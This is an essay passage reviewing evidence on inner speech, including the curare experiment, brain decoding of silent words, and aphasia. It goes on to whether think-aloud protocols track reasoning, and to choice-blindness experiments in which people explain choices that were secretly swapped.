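Nalborczyk, Grandchamp and colleagues (2020), in *Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?*, recorded facial muscle activity while 25 students said made-up words aloud, said them silently, or just listened to them. Some words, such as "mumu", need rounded lips, while others, such as "gigi", need spread lips. During silent speech, activity in the lower lip averaged about 1.3 standard deviations above its resting level. It was nearly as high, at 1.1, when the students only listened, and about 12 when they spoke aloud. A computer program using the activity of four facial muscles correctly identified which kind of word a student had said 85% of the time for words spoken aloud, but 47% of the time for silent words, which is no better than chance.

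Nalborczyk and colleagues mention another group that identified silently spoken digits with a median accuracy of 92%. That group used seven sensors and kept adjusting their positions to get the best results. Two of the 25 students also seemed to produce distinguishable patterns. So some people's silent words can probably be identified from their muscle activity, at least when they pronounce them deliberately, but Watson needed this to be true of everyone who thinks in words.

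Movement may still help thinking. In an experiment the German researcher Schilling described in 1929, a teacher named Karn watched 100 children read silently and then asked them about the text. Among the ablest children, 89% of those who moved their lips understood it fully, compared with 60% of those who didn't, and Karn found the same pattern at other levels of ability. The measures were rough, and keener children may have been more likely both to move their lips and to read carefully. But if moving the lips helps a child follow a story, it is an aid to thinking, like counting on one's fingers.

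### The curare experiment

Curare is a plant poison that stops nerves from activating the muscles people use to move, speak and breathe. In 1947 Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist, had colleagues give him about two and a half times as much of its active ingredient as it would take to stop his breathing, while they kept him alive with artificial respiration. They wanted to know whether the drug also dulled the mind, as some surgeons hoped. The experiment was also a drastic version of the one Watson had proposed.

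Smith's brain waves stayed normal and still responded to what he saw when his colleagues lifted his eyelids. He answered yes-or-no questions correctly for as long as he could move an eyebrow. After that he could not respond. When the drug wore off, he said he had been fully conscious throughout, and he described what people had said and done around him.

Smith's colleagues had been in the room and could check his memories, which are good evidence that he was perceiving and remembering while paralysed. We have only his word that his thinking remained clear. He was a single volunteer studying himself, but one person who thinks without moving is enough to refute a claim about everyone. Surgical patients given a similar drug with too little anaesthetic have also woken up able to repeat what the surgeons said.

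A defender of Watson could reply in two ways. The first is that some slight activity might have survived in Smith's speech muscles, since nobody recorded from them, although this is unlikely at that dose. The second is that curare spares the heart, the gut and the glands, and Watson did say that people think with the whole body. But this reply gives up most of what made the theory interesting, because the gut can hardly respond differently when a person thinks "17 times 6" than when they think "17 times 7".

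### Reading silent words from the brain

Even if silent speech does not need the muscles, it might still use the parts of the brain that control them. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from tiny electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with paralysis. Three could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand their speech. The fourth, who was on a ventilator, could move only his eyes.

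The researchers first used seven short words. In the brain areas most involved in speech, saying a word silently produced much the same pattern of activity as trying to say it aloud, but weaker. The two could still be told apart because trying to speak added a signal of its own. This was also true of the man who could move only his eyes, although an observer would have seen nothing whether he was trying to speak or only imagining it.

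Three of the participants then silently spoke whole sentences while a computer turned the recordings into text. The researchers measured errors as a share of the words in each sentence.

| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14%, 24% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26% to 54% |

The computer's accuracy ranged from about six words in seven with a small vocabulary to fewer than half with a large one. Earlier work on a different part of the brain, the supramarginal gyrus, also found large differences between people. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024), a computer choosing among eight silently spoken words was right 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

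These people had been asked to speak silently. To test whether they also did so unprompted, Kunz and colleagues had one participant memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, the speech area of her motor cortex carried information about all three arrows. The researchers detected no such information when she had to remember a single arrow, or the same kind of sequence drawn as a line, which she could picture. The signal was stronger when they asked her to memorise the arrows in words than when they asked her to memorise them as an image. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to count in words, and the numbers the computer detected tended to rise as they counted.

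The results for freer thought were much worse. When the researchers asked people to think about a favourite film quotation, for example, the computer produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish.

Much of this fits Skinner's view, since it suggests that silent speech is a reduced form of speaking. But the patterns were also similar when people listened to a word or read it, and for one participant the computer identified words she heard more accurately (92%) than words she tried to say (80%). Since hearing a word isn't a reduced form of saying it, some of the shared activity may represent how the word sounds, whoever is speaking, which would be closer to the auditory image an introspectionist would expect.

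### People who report little inner speech

Even if silent speech is a kind of speaking, people may not need it to think. In 2024 the psychologists Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared about 90 adults, half of whom reported a lot of inner speech and half very little. Those who reported little did worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. They were just as good at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought depended partly on silently telling oneself what to do next.

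The rhyming result suggests that these reports track a real difference, because people who seldom hear words in their heads should find it harder to compare sounds silently. But the participants had some inner speech, and they may have used it for the rhymes without noticing much of it. People also differ in what they count as inner speech. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, one man said that he often saw words as if on a teleprompter instead of hearing or saying them. He was unaware of his own language problems, which makes his description hard to assess. Such reports fit Hurlburt's finding that people sometimes describe definite thoughts without words, but they can't rule out silent speech.

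### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. It provides a stronger test because researchers can measure how much language a person has left. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could not reliably tell from a sentence such as "the lion killed the man" who had killed whom. The men could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered just as much.

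*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, which impairs both speaking and understanding language. Strokes had destroyed much of the left side of their brains, including most of the areas that process language. Both could match many words to pictures, but neither could name a single picture aloud. They could still tell whether a pictured event was plausible, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, or implausible, such as a criminal arresting a police officer. According to *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025), people who have lost much of their grammar can also work out causes from pictures.

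Other patients do much worse. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reports on 17 people with global aphasia. Some did almost normally on nonverbal tests, others had trouble mainly with attention and recognition, and the rest had severe difficulties of every kind. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* finds that reasoning suffers when people lose core language abilities, and argues that the patients who reasoned well despite supposedly severe aphasia had kept more language than others assumed.

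That is a reasonable worry about people who can still match words to pictures. But if all reasoning is silent speech, good performance by someone with very little language is much harder to explain than poor performance. Poor performance does not show that reasoning needs language, because a large stroke can damage both simply by damaging a lot of brain.

Some of these patients may still talk to themselves better than to others. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* tested this with silent rhymes and found that people with three common types of aphasia had great difficulty with them, so in many cases silent speech is impaired too. It seems unlikely that the men who could subtract were silently speaking sentences they could no longer understand.

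### Whether anything could refute covert behaviour

So thinking is not muscular speech, and at least some of it is probably not speech of any kind. A follower of Skinner could accept both conclusions and still call thinking covert behaviour. She could say that if Smith's muscles were still, his thinking was covert behaviour in the nerves, and that if the patients with aphasia had no words, they were covertly seeing rather than speaking. Staddon, who calls himself a behaviourist, complains that Watson's "covert responses" only sound observable. If covert behaviour means whatever happens in people when they think, then "thinking is covert behaviour" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it.

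Rachlin argues in the abstract of *Is talking to yourself thinking?* that Skinner's principles commit him to identifying thinking with covert movements of the speech muscles, not with the feeling of those movements. On that reading, the claim that thinking is silent speech is falsifiable, and the curare experiment is strong evidence that it is false. A follower of Skinner could avoid this conclusion only by counting nerve activity without movement as behaviour.

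A behaviourist can answer that specific claims about covert behaviour are testable. One such claim is that silently speaking a word is a reduced form of saying it aloud. As Kunz and colleagues pointed out, the brain might instead have used unrelated patterns for the two, which would have made the claim wrong. She can also predict that a silent word will have some of the same effects as a spoken one, which could easily have turned out false. For example, the brain responds less to the sound of one's own voice than to the same sound from elsewhere. In *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* (2025), 129 people silently produced a syllable at the moment they heard one, and part of the brain's response to the sound was weaker when the two syllables matched.

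A behaviourist can say that the general claim that all thinking is covert behaviour was meant as advice to explain thinking with the same principles as other behaviour, not as a hypothesis, and that psychologists should judge it by how many good explanations it leads to. This is a fair answer, and the general claim that "I think" reports an inner state is no easier to refute. But if she gives this answer, she can no longer cite the recordings of silent speech as proof that all thinking is behaviour. They support the idea where she can say which public behaviour a thought resembles, as when someone silently counts shapes. She has much less evidence in the case of Dürr at Würzburg, who apparently had a rule about triangles in mind without saying it to himself or picturing it. Until someone can say what he was covertly doing, and how we would know if he wasn't doing it, describing his thought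 as behaviour doesn't explain it.

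## Does thinking aloud report the steps that lead to the answer?

Dürr described his unfinished thought about triangles only after he had given his answer. Ericsson and Simon preferred people to talk while they were still working, and to voice their thoughts without describing or explaining them. *Verbal Reports in the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (Cabello Luque and O'Hora, 2016) reproduces the usual instructions, which tell a participant to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself". The participant warms up on an easy sum, such as 127 plus 35, and if she goes quiet later, the experimenter reminds her to keep talking. Researchers transcribe the recording, called a protocol, cut it into short pieces, and usually have at least two people independently sort the pieces into categories.

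Ericsson and Simon treated a think-aloud protocol much like a reaction time or a record of eye movements, as data for a theory to explain. They did not assume that it accurately described anything, so people with very different views of the mind can use the method. An introspectionist may take the words as a description of inner states, while Watson took them as the thinking itself. But Ericsson and Simon thought that psychologists who record people talking need a theory of how people produce the talk, just as anyone who weighs an object relies on some theory of how the scales work.

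### What a person can read out

Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds what a person is attending to or has just attended to. They estimate that it holds perhaps four familiar items. Long-term memory holds far more, but the person has to bring an item back into short-term memory before reporting it. Storing something new in long-term memory takes around eight to ten seconds of attention, so much of what the person thinks during a task leaves no lasting trace.

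So she should report best when she says what is in short-term memory while it is still there. If the experimenter asks as soon as she finishes a short problem, some of it will remain and help her recall the rest. After fifty problems, "How did you do these?" is much harder to answer. She might remember one problem and generalise from it, do one again in her head and describe that, or say how people ought to do such problems. The experimenter could not tell from her answer which she had done. If the experimenter asks "why", there may be nothing in memory to recall.

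Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation by how much work a person has to do before she can speak. At Level 1, she says aloud something that is already in words. If she is silently repeating "carry three", she says "carry three", which should neither change nor slow her thinking. At Level 2, she has to put into words something she is thinking about in another form. For example, if she pictures the tile numbered 3 sliding left across a puzzle, she might say "move three left". This takes time, and she may leave things out when she is busy, but she should still solve the puzzle in the same way.

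Level 3 covers requests for more than a participant's passing thoughts. She may have to pick out thoughts of a certain kind, as drivers do when researchers ask them to report every hazard they see, or she may have to work out her reasons. She then attends to things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change what she does next.

### One multiplication

Ericsson and Simon use 17 × 45 to show what short-term memory might hold and what protocol a woman could produce by working out the problem aloud.

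| What she says | The step it implies |
|---|---|
| "Seven fives, thirty-five. Carry three." | 7 × 5 = 35, and she keeps the 3 in mind |
| "Seven fours, twenty-eight. Thirty-one." | 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 3 = 31 |
| "Three hundred and fifteen." | 7 × 45 = 315, which she now has to remember |
| "And four hundred and fifty." | 10 × 45 = 450 |
| "Seven hundred and sixty-five." | 315 + 450 = 765 |

She doesn't say how she knew that seven fives are thirty-five. On their account, she retrieved it from long-term memory in a single step, so she had no intermediate steps to report.

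Her brother might do the same problem by subtracting 3 × 45 = 135 from 20 × 45 = 900. He also gets 765, but the two methods should take different amounts of time on other problems. On 19 × 45, he has less to do, because he can subtract 45 from 900 without first multiplying it by three. She still has two digits to multiply, a carry and a final addition. Ericsson and Simon expected each reportable step to last a second or two, so he should be at least a second faster on 19 × 45 than on 17 × 45, while she should be no faster. If she is reliably faster too, we have some reason to doubt her protocol.

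Mistakes can also help show which method someone used. If she forgets the carried 3, she gets 285 instead of 315, and a final answer of 735. If he forgets to borrow when he subtracts 135 from 900, he gets 865. One wrong answer proves little, since people make many kinds of mistakes. But if she says she multiplies digit by digit and keeps making the mistakes that her brother's method produces, she is probably not using the method she describes.

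This is a fairly strict test of tracking. The problem and the answer stay the same while the method varies, so a speaker can't report her method accurately just by looking at the problem and the answer, which everyone can see. Researchers can hardly ever run this test on an explanation like "because of the light".

Protocols can also reveal false starts. *Tell Us What You Really Think* applies the method to trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second. A person who correctly says "second" may have thought "first" before correcting herself, and researchers couldn't tell that from her answer alone.

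### Whether talking changes the thinking

An accurate protocol would be of limited use if talking changed how people thought. Ericsson and Simon therefore looked for studies that compared people thinking aloud with people working silently. In one, Karpf had 40 people think aloud and 20 work silently as they learned which feature, such as size or colour, made one letter in a pair correct. Those who talked solved as many problems as the others but took about 50% longer. In a study of mental multiplication, Dansereau and Gregg had someone say every step aloud and found no reliable loss of speed.

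Newell and Simon had seven people think aloud while looking for proofs in logic. They compared every step these people tried, including the dead ends, with the steps of 64 people who had worked silently on the same two problems. Both groups explored much the same possibilities about equally often. This is better evidence than matching scores, because people can reach the same answer in different ways.

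Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, thought most earlier studies had been too small or had measured too little. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem over several two-hour sessions. Each student did one kind silently, one while thinking aloud, and the other two with a report after each problem.

| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent and aloud |
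|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 points lower | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Solving five-letter anagrams | no reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Completing a visual pattern | no reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

The drop in performance on addition is consistent with Ericsson and Simon's warning that talking could disrupt tasks in which people have to keep many partial results in mind. The results for gambles are harder to explain with their theory. A student might have to choose between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. On average these are worth about $2.21 and $2.32, so she has to multiply quite carefully to see that the second is better. The numbers are easy to put into words, so according to their theory, talking should not have affected students' choices.

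Russo and colleagues suggest that students who knew someone was listening may have done the tedious multiplication properly instead of taking a short cut. If so, having a listener changed how they chose, and the instruction to "act as if you are alone" had not worked. Only six students did each task aloud and another six did it silently, so one or two who were unusually good at mental arithmetic could also account for some of the difference.

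A much larger body of evidence favours Ericsson and Simon. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. On this estimate, thinking aloud accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. The result held when they allowed for whether a task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than silent people, and every kind of report tended to make tasks take longer.

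An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues also found no reliable change when they averaged over their four tasks, although thinking aloud seemed to improve performance on one and worsen it on another. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud doesn't generally change how well people perform, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a new task. Russo and colleagues advise researchers to include a silent group each time, which seems sensible, although it adds to the cost of a study.

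In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith asked some participants to give a reason for each move. Those participants needed fewer moves than the others, and later did better on a harder version with six disks. Wilder and Harvey then found that people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the benefit came from looking for a reason, whether or not it was spoken.

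This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn people's reasons by asking for them while they work. A woman who says "I'm moving the small one to free the big one" may be right about why she made that move, but if nobody had asked, she might have moved a different disk for no reason she could name.

### Reports given straight afterwards

One way to avoid interfering with the task is to ask for a report after the person has finished. Ericsson and Simon thought such reports could be useful if the task was short and the person was asked immediately afterwards. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, most problems took less than a minute, and students reported immediately after pressing a button to answer. When reporting, some students could see only their answer, while others could also see the original problem.

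For addition, students who thought aloud made an average of 10.1 separate statements per problem, while those who saw only their answer made 7.6. The second group had apparently forgotten some of what they did. They made 82% fewer statements about early steps, such as adding the first column, but only 30% fewer about late steps. For the visual patterns, the total was 74% lower.

The students who could see the sum again made 13.3 statements on average, about a third more than the students who had thought aloud throughout. Russo and colleagues suspect that they partly did the sum again and reported that. They could have done this in good faith, since people often start adding when they look at a column of figures. The extra statements might be correct, because there are few ways to add from right to left, but then the students would have been right by inference, like the tenants who all said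 "the light".

These figures are uncertain because only three students did each task in each of these two conditions, and some people are more talkative than others. Russo and colleagues also had no perfect record to check the reports against, so some of the extra steps may be ones that students who were thinking aloud took but did not mention. Reporting afterwards did not fully prevent interference either, since on some tasks students who worked silently scored differently when they knew they would have to report.

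### The silent dog

Even if talking doesn't change what people do, the talk might be idle. Someone can hum while she irons without the humming doing anything for the shirts. In 1986 the behaviour analyst Steven Hayes, reviewing a book by Ericsson and Simon, proposed three checks to find out whether what people say helps to control what they do. He called the method the silent dog, after the Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes learns something important from a dog that did not bark. As Cabello Luque and O'Hora explain, the checks are these:

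1. Compare people who talk with people who stay silent. They should perform equally well.
2. Disrupt the talk, for example by having people recite the alphabet as they work. They should perform differently.
3. Give a record of the talk to new people who are about to do the task. It should change what they do, in a way that fits what it says.

Suppose a man assembling a bookcase mutters "long screws in the sides, short ones in the back". If he does equally well in silence, either he is saying the same sort of thing to himself or the words don't matter, and this result fits both. If he starts using the wrong screws when he has to recite the alphabet, that suggests he needs words of some kind, though perhaps not the ones he was muttering. If his sister then reads a transcript and sorts the screws as he did, the muttered words can at least guide someone through the job. The simplest explanation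 for all three results is that he was guiding himself with much the same instruction, aloud or silently.

Reciting the alphabet also takes attention, so he might have made mistakes even if he had been working from a picture in his head. An experimenter could control for this by comparing the recitation with an equally demanding distraction that involves no words. A bystander's clear commentary could also help his sister just as much, even though it had played no part in his own work. The third check is still valuable because it lets an experimenter manipulate the talk. Researchers do something similar when they edit a language model's reasoning trace to see whether its answer changes.

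Behaviour analysts require less of think-aloud reports than cognitive psychologists do. They ask whether what a person says aloud serves the same function as what she would have said to herself, even if the wording differs. Cabello Luque and O'Hora argue that nobody could check whether the wording was the same anyway, because silent speech is private.

Cabello, Luciano and colleagues (2004), in *Human Schedule Performance, Protocol Analysis, and the "Silent Dog" Methodology*, tried the first two checks on 12 students. Each student moved a circle across a grid on a screen. Sometimes the circle moved only after exactly eight presses of the space bar, and at other times only after a pause of at least three seconds and then a single press. The students had to discover these rules themselves. Half of them thought aloud, and half of each group sometimes had to do a second task as well, such as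 spelling "table" backwards.

Students who talked did about as well as those who didn't. For the second check, Cabello and colleagues show the record of one student who had been moving the circle steadily but made no correct moves during the distractions. However, students got used to the distractions, and by the end there was no difference between students who had them and students who didn't. The researchers did not run the third check. They relied on earlier studies in which people did better on tasks that depended on timing if experimenters had encouraged them to count.

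Among the six students who talked, those who counted aloud tended to adapt better to both rules (a correlation of 0.76), while those who described what was happening tended to adapt worse (−0.87). With six people, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to be significant by the usual two-sided test, so the correlation with counting is weak evidence. The order of events in one student's record is more persuasive. This student hardly counted in the first session and never mastered the task, then began counting in the second session and soon got the eight presses right. When the rule changed, the student stopped counting and did badly, then started counting again and improved. The student may have begun to count because of a suspicion that numbers mattered, in which case the suspicion partly explains the improvement. Still, reliably pressing a key exactly eight times seems to require something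 like counting.

Few studies have used all three checks. Taylor and O'Reilly did so when they taught children with developmental delays to shop. The children did as well silently as aloud, did worse when they had to repeat random numbers, and followed instructions that the researchers then used successfully with other children. Other researchers have reported similar results with two boys with autism and with adults learning about safety at work. Cabello Luque and O'Hora note that the procedures vary widely between studies. *Verbal Mediation During Auditory Equivalence Class Formation Using Go/No-Go Successive Matching-to-Sample* suggests that talking during these experiments may sometimes interfere with people's initial test performance, though several studies it cites found no such harm.

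### What thinking aloud leaves out

Much of what people do never reaches short-term memory in a form they could report. They can recognise a familiar face or word in a tenth of a second or less, and on Ericsson and Simon's account the steps involved leave nothing in short-term memory to report. Practice has a similar effect. Two of Dansereau's faster multipliers eventually said only the problem and a few intermediate results, and they found that saying more got in the way. Cabello and colleagues' students also said less, and more briefly, as they went on. So beginners may give fuller protocols than experts, although researchers often want to learn how experts do the task.

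Short-term memory can also hold things that are hard to put into words. People who solve a puzzle with their hands tend to give incomplete protocols. Some experimenters have dealt with this by having them tell someone else which piece to move, but that changes the task, because people then have to plan moves they could otherwise have tried out. People can also say only one word at a time, so they can't keep up with the simultaneous pictures and words that Hurlburt's participants described. And when a sudden noise or a surge of feeling changes what someone is thinking about, they may be able to say what they were thinking before and after, but not how they got from one to the other.

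A gap in a protocol is therefore hard to interpret. If a woman says "four hundred and fifty" and then "seven hundred and sixty-five", she may have added 315 without mentioning it, or she may have recognised the answer from having done the problem before. Her timing might help to show which. Timing would help much less with the tenant. If the tenant had thought aloud as she walked round the flat, we might know that she noticed the windows before she asked about the rent, and that she said "sixth one today" on the stairs, but we still wouldn't know whether she would have signed the lease if it had been the first flat she saw that day.

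## Explanations given when the real cause is hidden from the speaker

Nobody can show that a particular tenant is wrong to say "because of the light", just as Nisbett and Wilson couldn't say which shoppers the position of the stockings had swayed. To catch one person giving a false reason, researchers need a situation where they know the reason can't be true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to create one.

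### Swapping the chosen face

The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some rounds, the participant then picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter had hidden a card with the other face behind each photograph. In about two seconds, he slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected.

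Two of the 120 participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and objected at once to 46 of them, or 13%. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. The 13% is a share of swaps, though later papers sometimes give it as a share of people. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no difference.

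The experimenters asked those who had noticed nothing to imagine an experiment in which someone secretly switched the faces, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the switch.

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers call people's failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

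### Reasons for a face they had rejected

The swap changes the visible evidence (*x*) but not whatever influenced the person while choosing (*w*). A report that depended only on *w* would therefore still describe the face the person originally chose.

After the experimenters secretly switched the photographs, some participants gave reasons that fit only the woman they had originally chosen, such as praising her smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Others gave reasons that fit only the new face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Johansson and colleagues counted a report as either kind only if all three raters agreed. Many reports could have applied to either woman because they mentioned features both women had.

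A person can miss a swap and still give reasons that fit their original choice. This may be quite common when the options are more complicated than faces. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that 62% of responses from people who missed a swap were consistent with their initial preferences, while 20% implied a significant change.

Johansson and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the two sets. People didn't laugh more or get lost for words more often when explaining a swapped face. They did question their own motives more often, but only in 5% of those explanations.

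People can sincerely give a false reason and find nothing odd about it. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, in which made-up reasons are the norm and somebody has to argue for the true ones. The similarity between reports about swapped and unswapped faces can't establish this, partly because the reports were too short to leave much room for differences. They averaged 33 characters for unswapped faces and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "she has kind eyes and looks friendly".

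The larger problem is one of probability. The swaps suggest that a made-up reason nearly always sounds ordinary, but what we want to know is how often an ordinary-sounding reason is made up:

P(made up | sounds ordinary) = P(sounds ordinary | made up) × P(made up) / P(sounds ordinary).

If true and made-up reasons both always sound ordinary, the probability that an ordinary-sounding reason is made up is just P(made up), the unknown number we started with. Similarly, a shopkeeper who finds that she can't tell forged notes from real ones has learned that her eye is unreliable, but not how many of the notes in her till are forged.

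### Jam, suspects and opinions

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had participants choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and then asked participants to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

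In another experiment, held in the street, pedestrians picked a person out of a line-up, and the researchers then presented someone else as the person they had picked. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that 68% did not object at once, and 40% still hadn't noticed when they filled in a questionnaire at the end.

In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions. People marked on a clipboard how far they agreed with a series of statements. When they turned the page, a slip of paper came away and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning, so someone who had agreed with a principle now seemed to have agreed with its reverse. The experimenter then asked the participants to explain some of their answers, and 69% of them missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. The same group altered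 people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and they noticed at most 22% of the alterations.

These results are harder to interpret than those from the face experiments. Most people can see merit in both sides of a moral dilemma, so someone who reads that he supports a policy and then lists its advantages may only be arguing for it, not explaining how he reached his opinion.

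### Why people let a swap pass

A person might say nothing about a swap because he has forgotten which face he chose. He might also sense that something is wrong but assume the mistake is his own, or he might know what happened and be reluctant to say so. His explanation is sincere only in the first two cases.

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out people being afraid to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) casts doubt on this. In it, psychologists in Tübingen tested 64 people on a computer, with eight swaps each and no sleight of hand. The 41 who chose between colour photographs objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs, and they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. They rarely picked out a pair that had not been swapped.

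Ten of the 41 had never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons for whatever picture they saw, which isn't confabulation because they didn't believe what they were saying.

The other 23 people chose between faces, as in the original experiment. The evidence from them is much weaker. They objected to 60% of the swaps but could later pick out only 29% of those they had let pass. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so some of these people may have noticed a swap and then forgotten it. But the later identifications could also overstate how much people noticed at the time, because someone who sees on the sheet which picture she prefers, and remembers explaining the other one, can work out that it was a swap.

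The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after unswapped choices, even when they didn't mention the swap. The Tübingen group takes this as a sign that people had noticed. An earlier team found something similar but attributed it to extra mental effort without awareness. We can't tell from pupil size alone which interpretation is right.

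Trust in the experimenter also matters. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 77, 41 and 442 people. Participants chose a face on a screen, saw it again and clicked a button to give a reason, such as "eyes" or "mouth". One button was labelled "I chose the other card".

In the first experiment, a fake Windows error interrupted the session after the first swap. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it and appeared either expert or incompetent. Between 11% and 15% of people in each group had caught the first swap. Of those who then met the incompetent researcher, 44% caught the next one, compared with 11% of those who met the expert and 13% of those who saw no error.

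The second experiment used gossip in the waiting room, and the third, run online, used only a welcome message that made the research team sound experienced or inexperienced. In both, people who expected incompetence caught more of the first swaps, but the difference soon faded. They also clicked "I chose the other card" slightly more often when there had been no swap. The cues may therefore have made people more willing to report a swap, whether or not they also made them better at noticing one. Even with the researcher who seemed incompetent, most people missed most swaps.

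*Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) reports that people accepted some options they hadn't chosen even when asked to look for swaps. This counts against explaining everything by trust or politeness. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most people would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. Vogel and colleagues suggest that choice blindness occurs when a person's belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the cues that something is wrong.

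Some made-up numbers show how this could be quite reasonable. Suppose a man gets a feeling of "that's not her" after 60% of swaps, and after 5% of unswapped choices because strangers' faces are confusing. If he thinks that one card in a thousand is wrong, the chance that his feeling is right is

(0.6 × 0.001) / (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1%, and he should ignore it. If he thinks that one card in five is wrong, the same feeling is right 75% of the time. He may then accept the wrong card with his memory in fair working order, because he trusts the experimenter more than he trusts his memory, and go on to look for what he must have liked in it.

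Whether people notice a swap depends partly on what they remember choosing. Pedestrians who had identified the right person in the line-up were more likely to realise later that someone had changed their answer. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also cites an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85% of swaps. But remembering a choice is different from knowing the reasons for it. A tenant given the keys to the wrong flat would surely notice, but she might still have no idea why she had chosen the right one.

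### Recalling the choice before explaining it

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people miss swaps because they never think back to the moment of choice. They repeated the card experiment with 30 students, who again made 15 choices, up to three of them swapped. After most swaps, the experimenter gave the student the wrong photograph and asked why he or she had chosen it. After one swap, the experimenter left the photograph face down and first interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes about how he or she had chosen.

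The interviewer asked the student to mentally return to the moment when the photographs appeared, hear the question again, and say what happened next. She never asked "why". If the student mentioned looking at the eyes, she asked how, and whether the rest of the face was also visible. Students described zooming in on a mouth, laying one remembered face over the other like tracing paper, or imagining how the woman would react if they said hello. At the end of the interview, they turned the photograph over.

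Students noticed 80% of the swaps that followed an interview (20 of 25) and 33% of the others (16 of 48). However, they reported most of those 20 only later, when the experiment was ending or after the experimenter had revealed the trick.

| Experiment | Swaps noticed at once | Including those identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 13% | 26% at most |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, no interview | 10% | 33% |
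| Petitmengin and colleagues, after an interview | 32% | 80% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

The interview roughly tripled the share of swaps that students noticed at once, but two thirds of the interviewed students still turned over the wrong photograph without objecting. The figure for swaps identified later also favours the interviewed choices, because when Petitmengin and colleagues asked which photographs might have been switched, a student could answer "This was when you asked me a lot of questions" without remembering the face.

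The interviewer also knew which cards were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but transcripts don't show the interviewer's tone or expression. The sample was small, and each student contributed several choices, which makes the results of the usual statistical tests look stronger than they are.

The interview probably had some effect. Most students who were not interviewed had forgotten the face, or failed to consult their memory, within seconds, while many who were interviewed could still recognise the mistake half an hour later. This fits the idea that people asked "why did you choose her?" simply look at the photograph in front of them and say what is nice about it. When nobody has swapped the photograph, people who do this will often give the right reasons, but only by inferring them.

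Petitmengin and colleagues go further and conclude that the students' detailed accounts of how they chose must be reliable too. That doesn't follow, because the swaps only test whether people know which face they chose, and nobody had an independent record of how they chose it. Answering questions about a face for half an hour is practice in remembering it, and a student who remembers the face well could still be wrong about the tracing paper.

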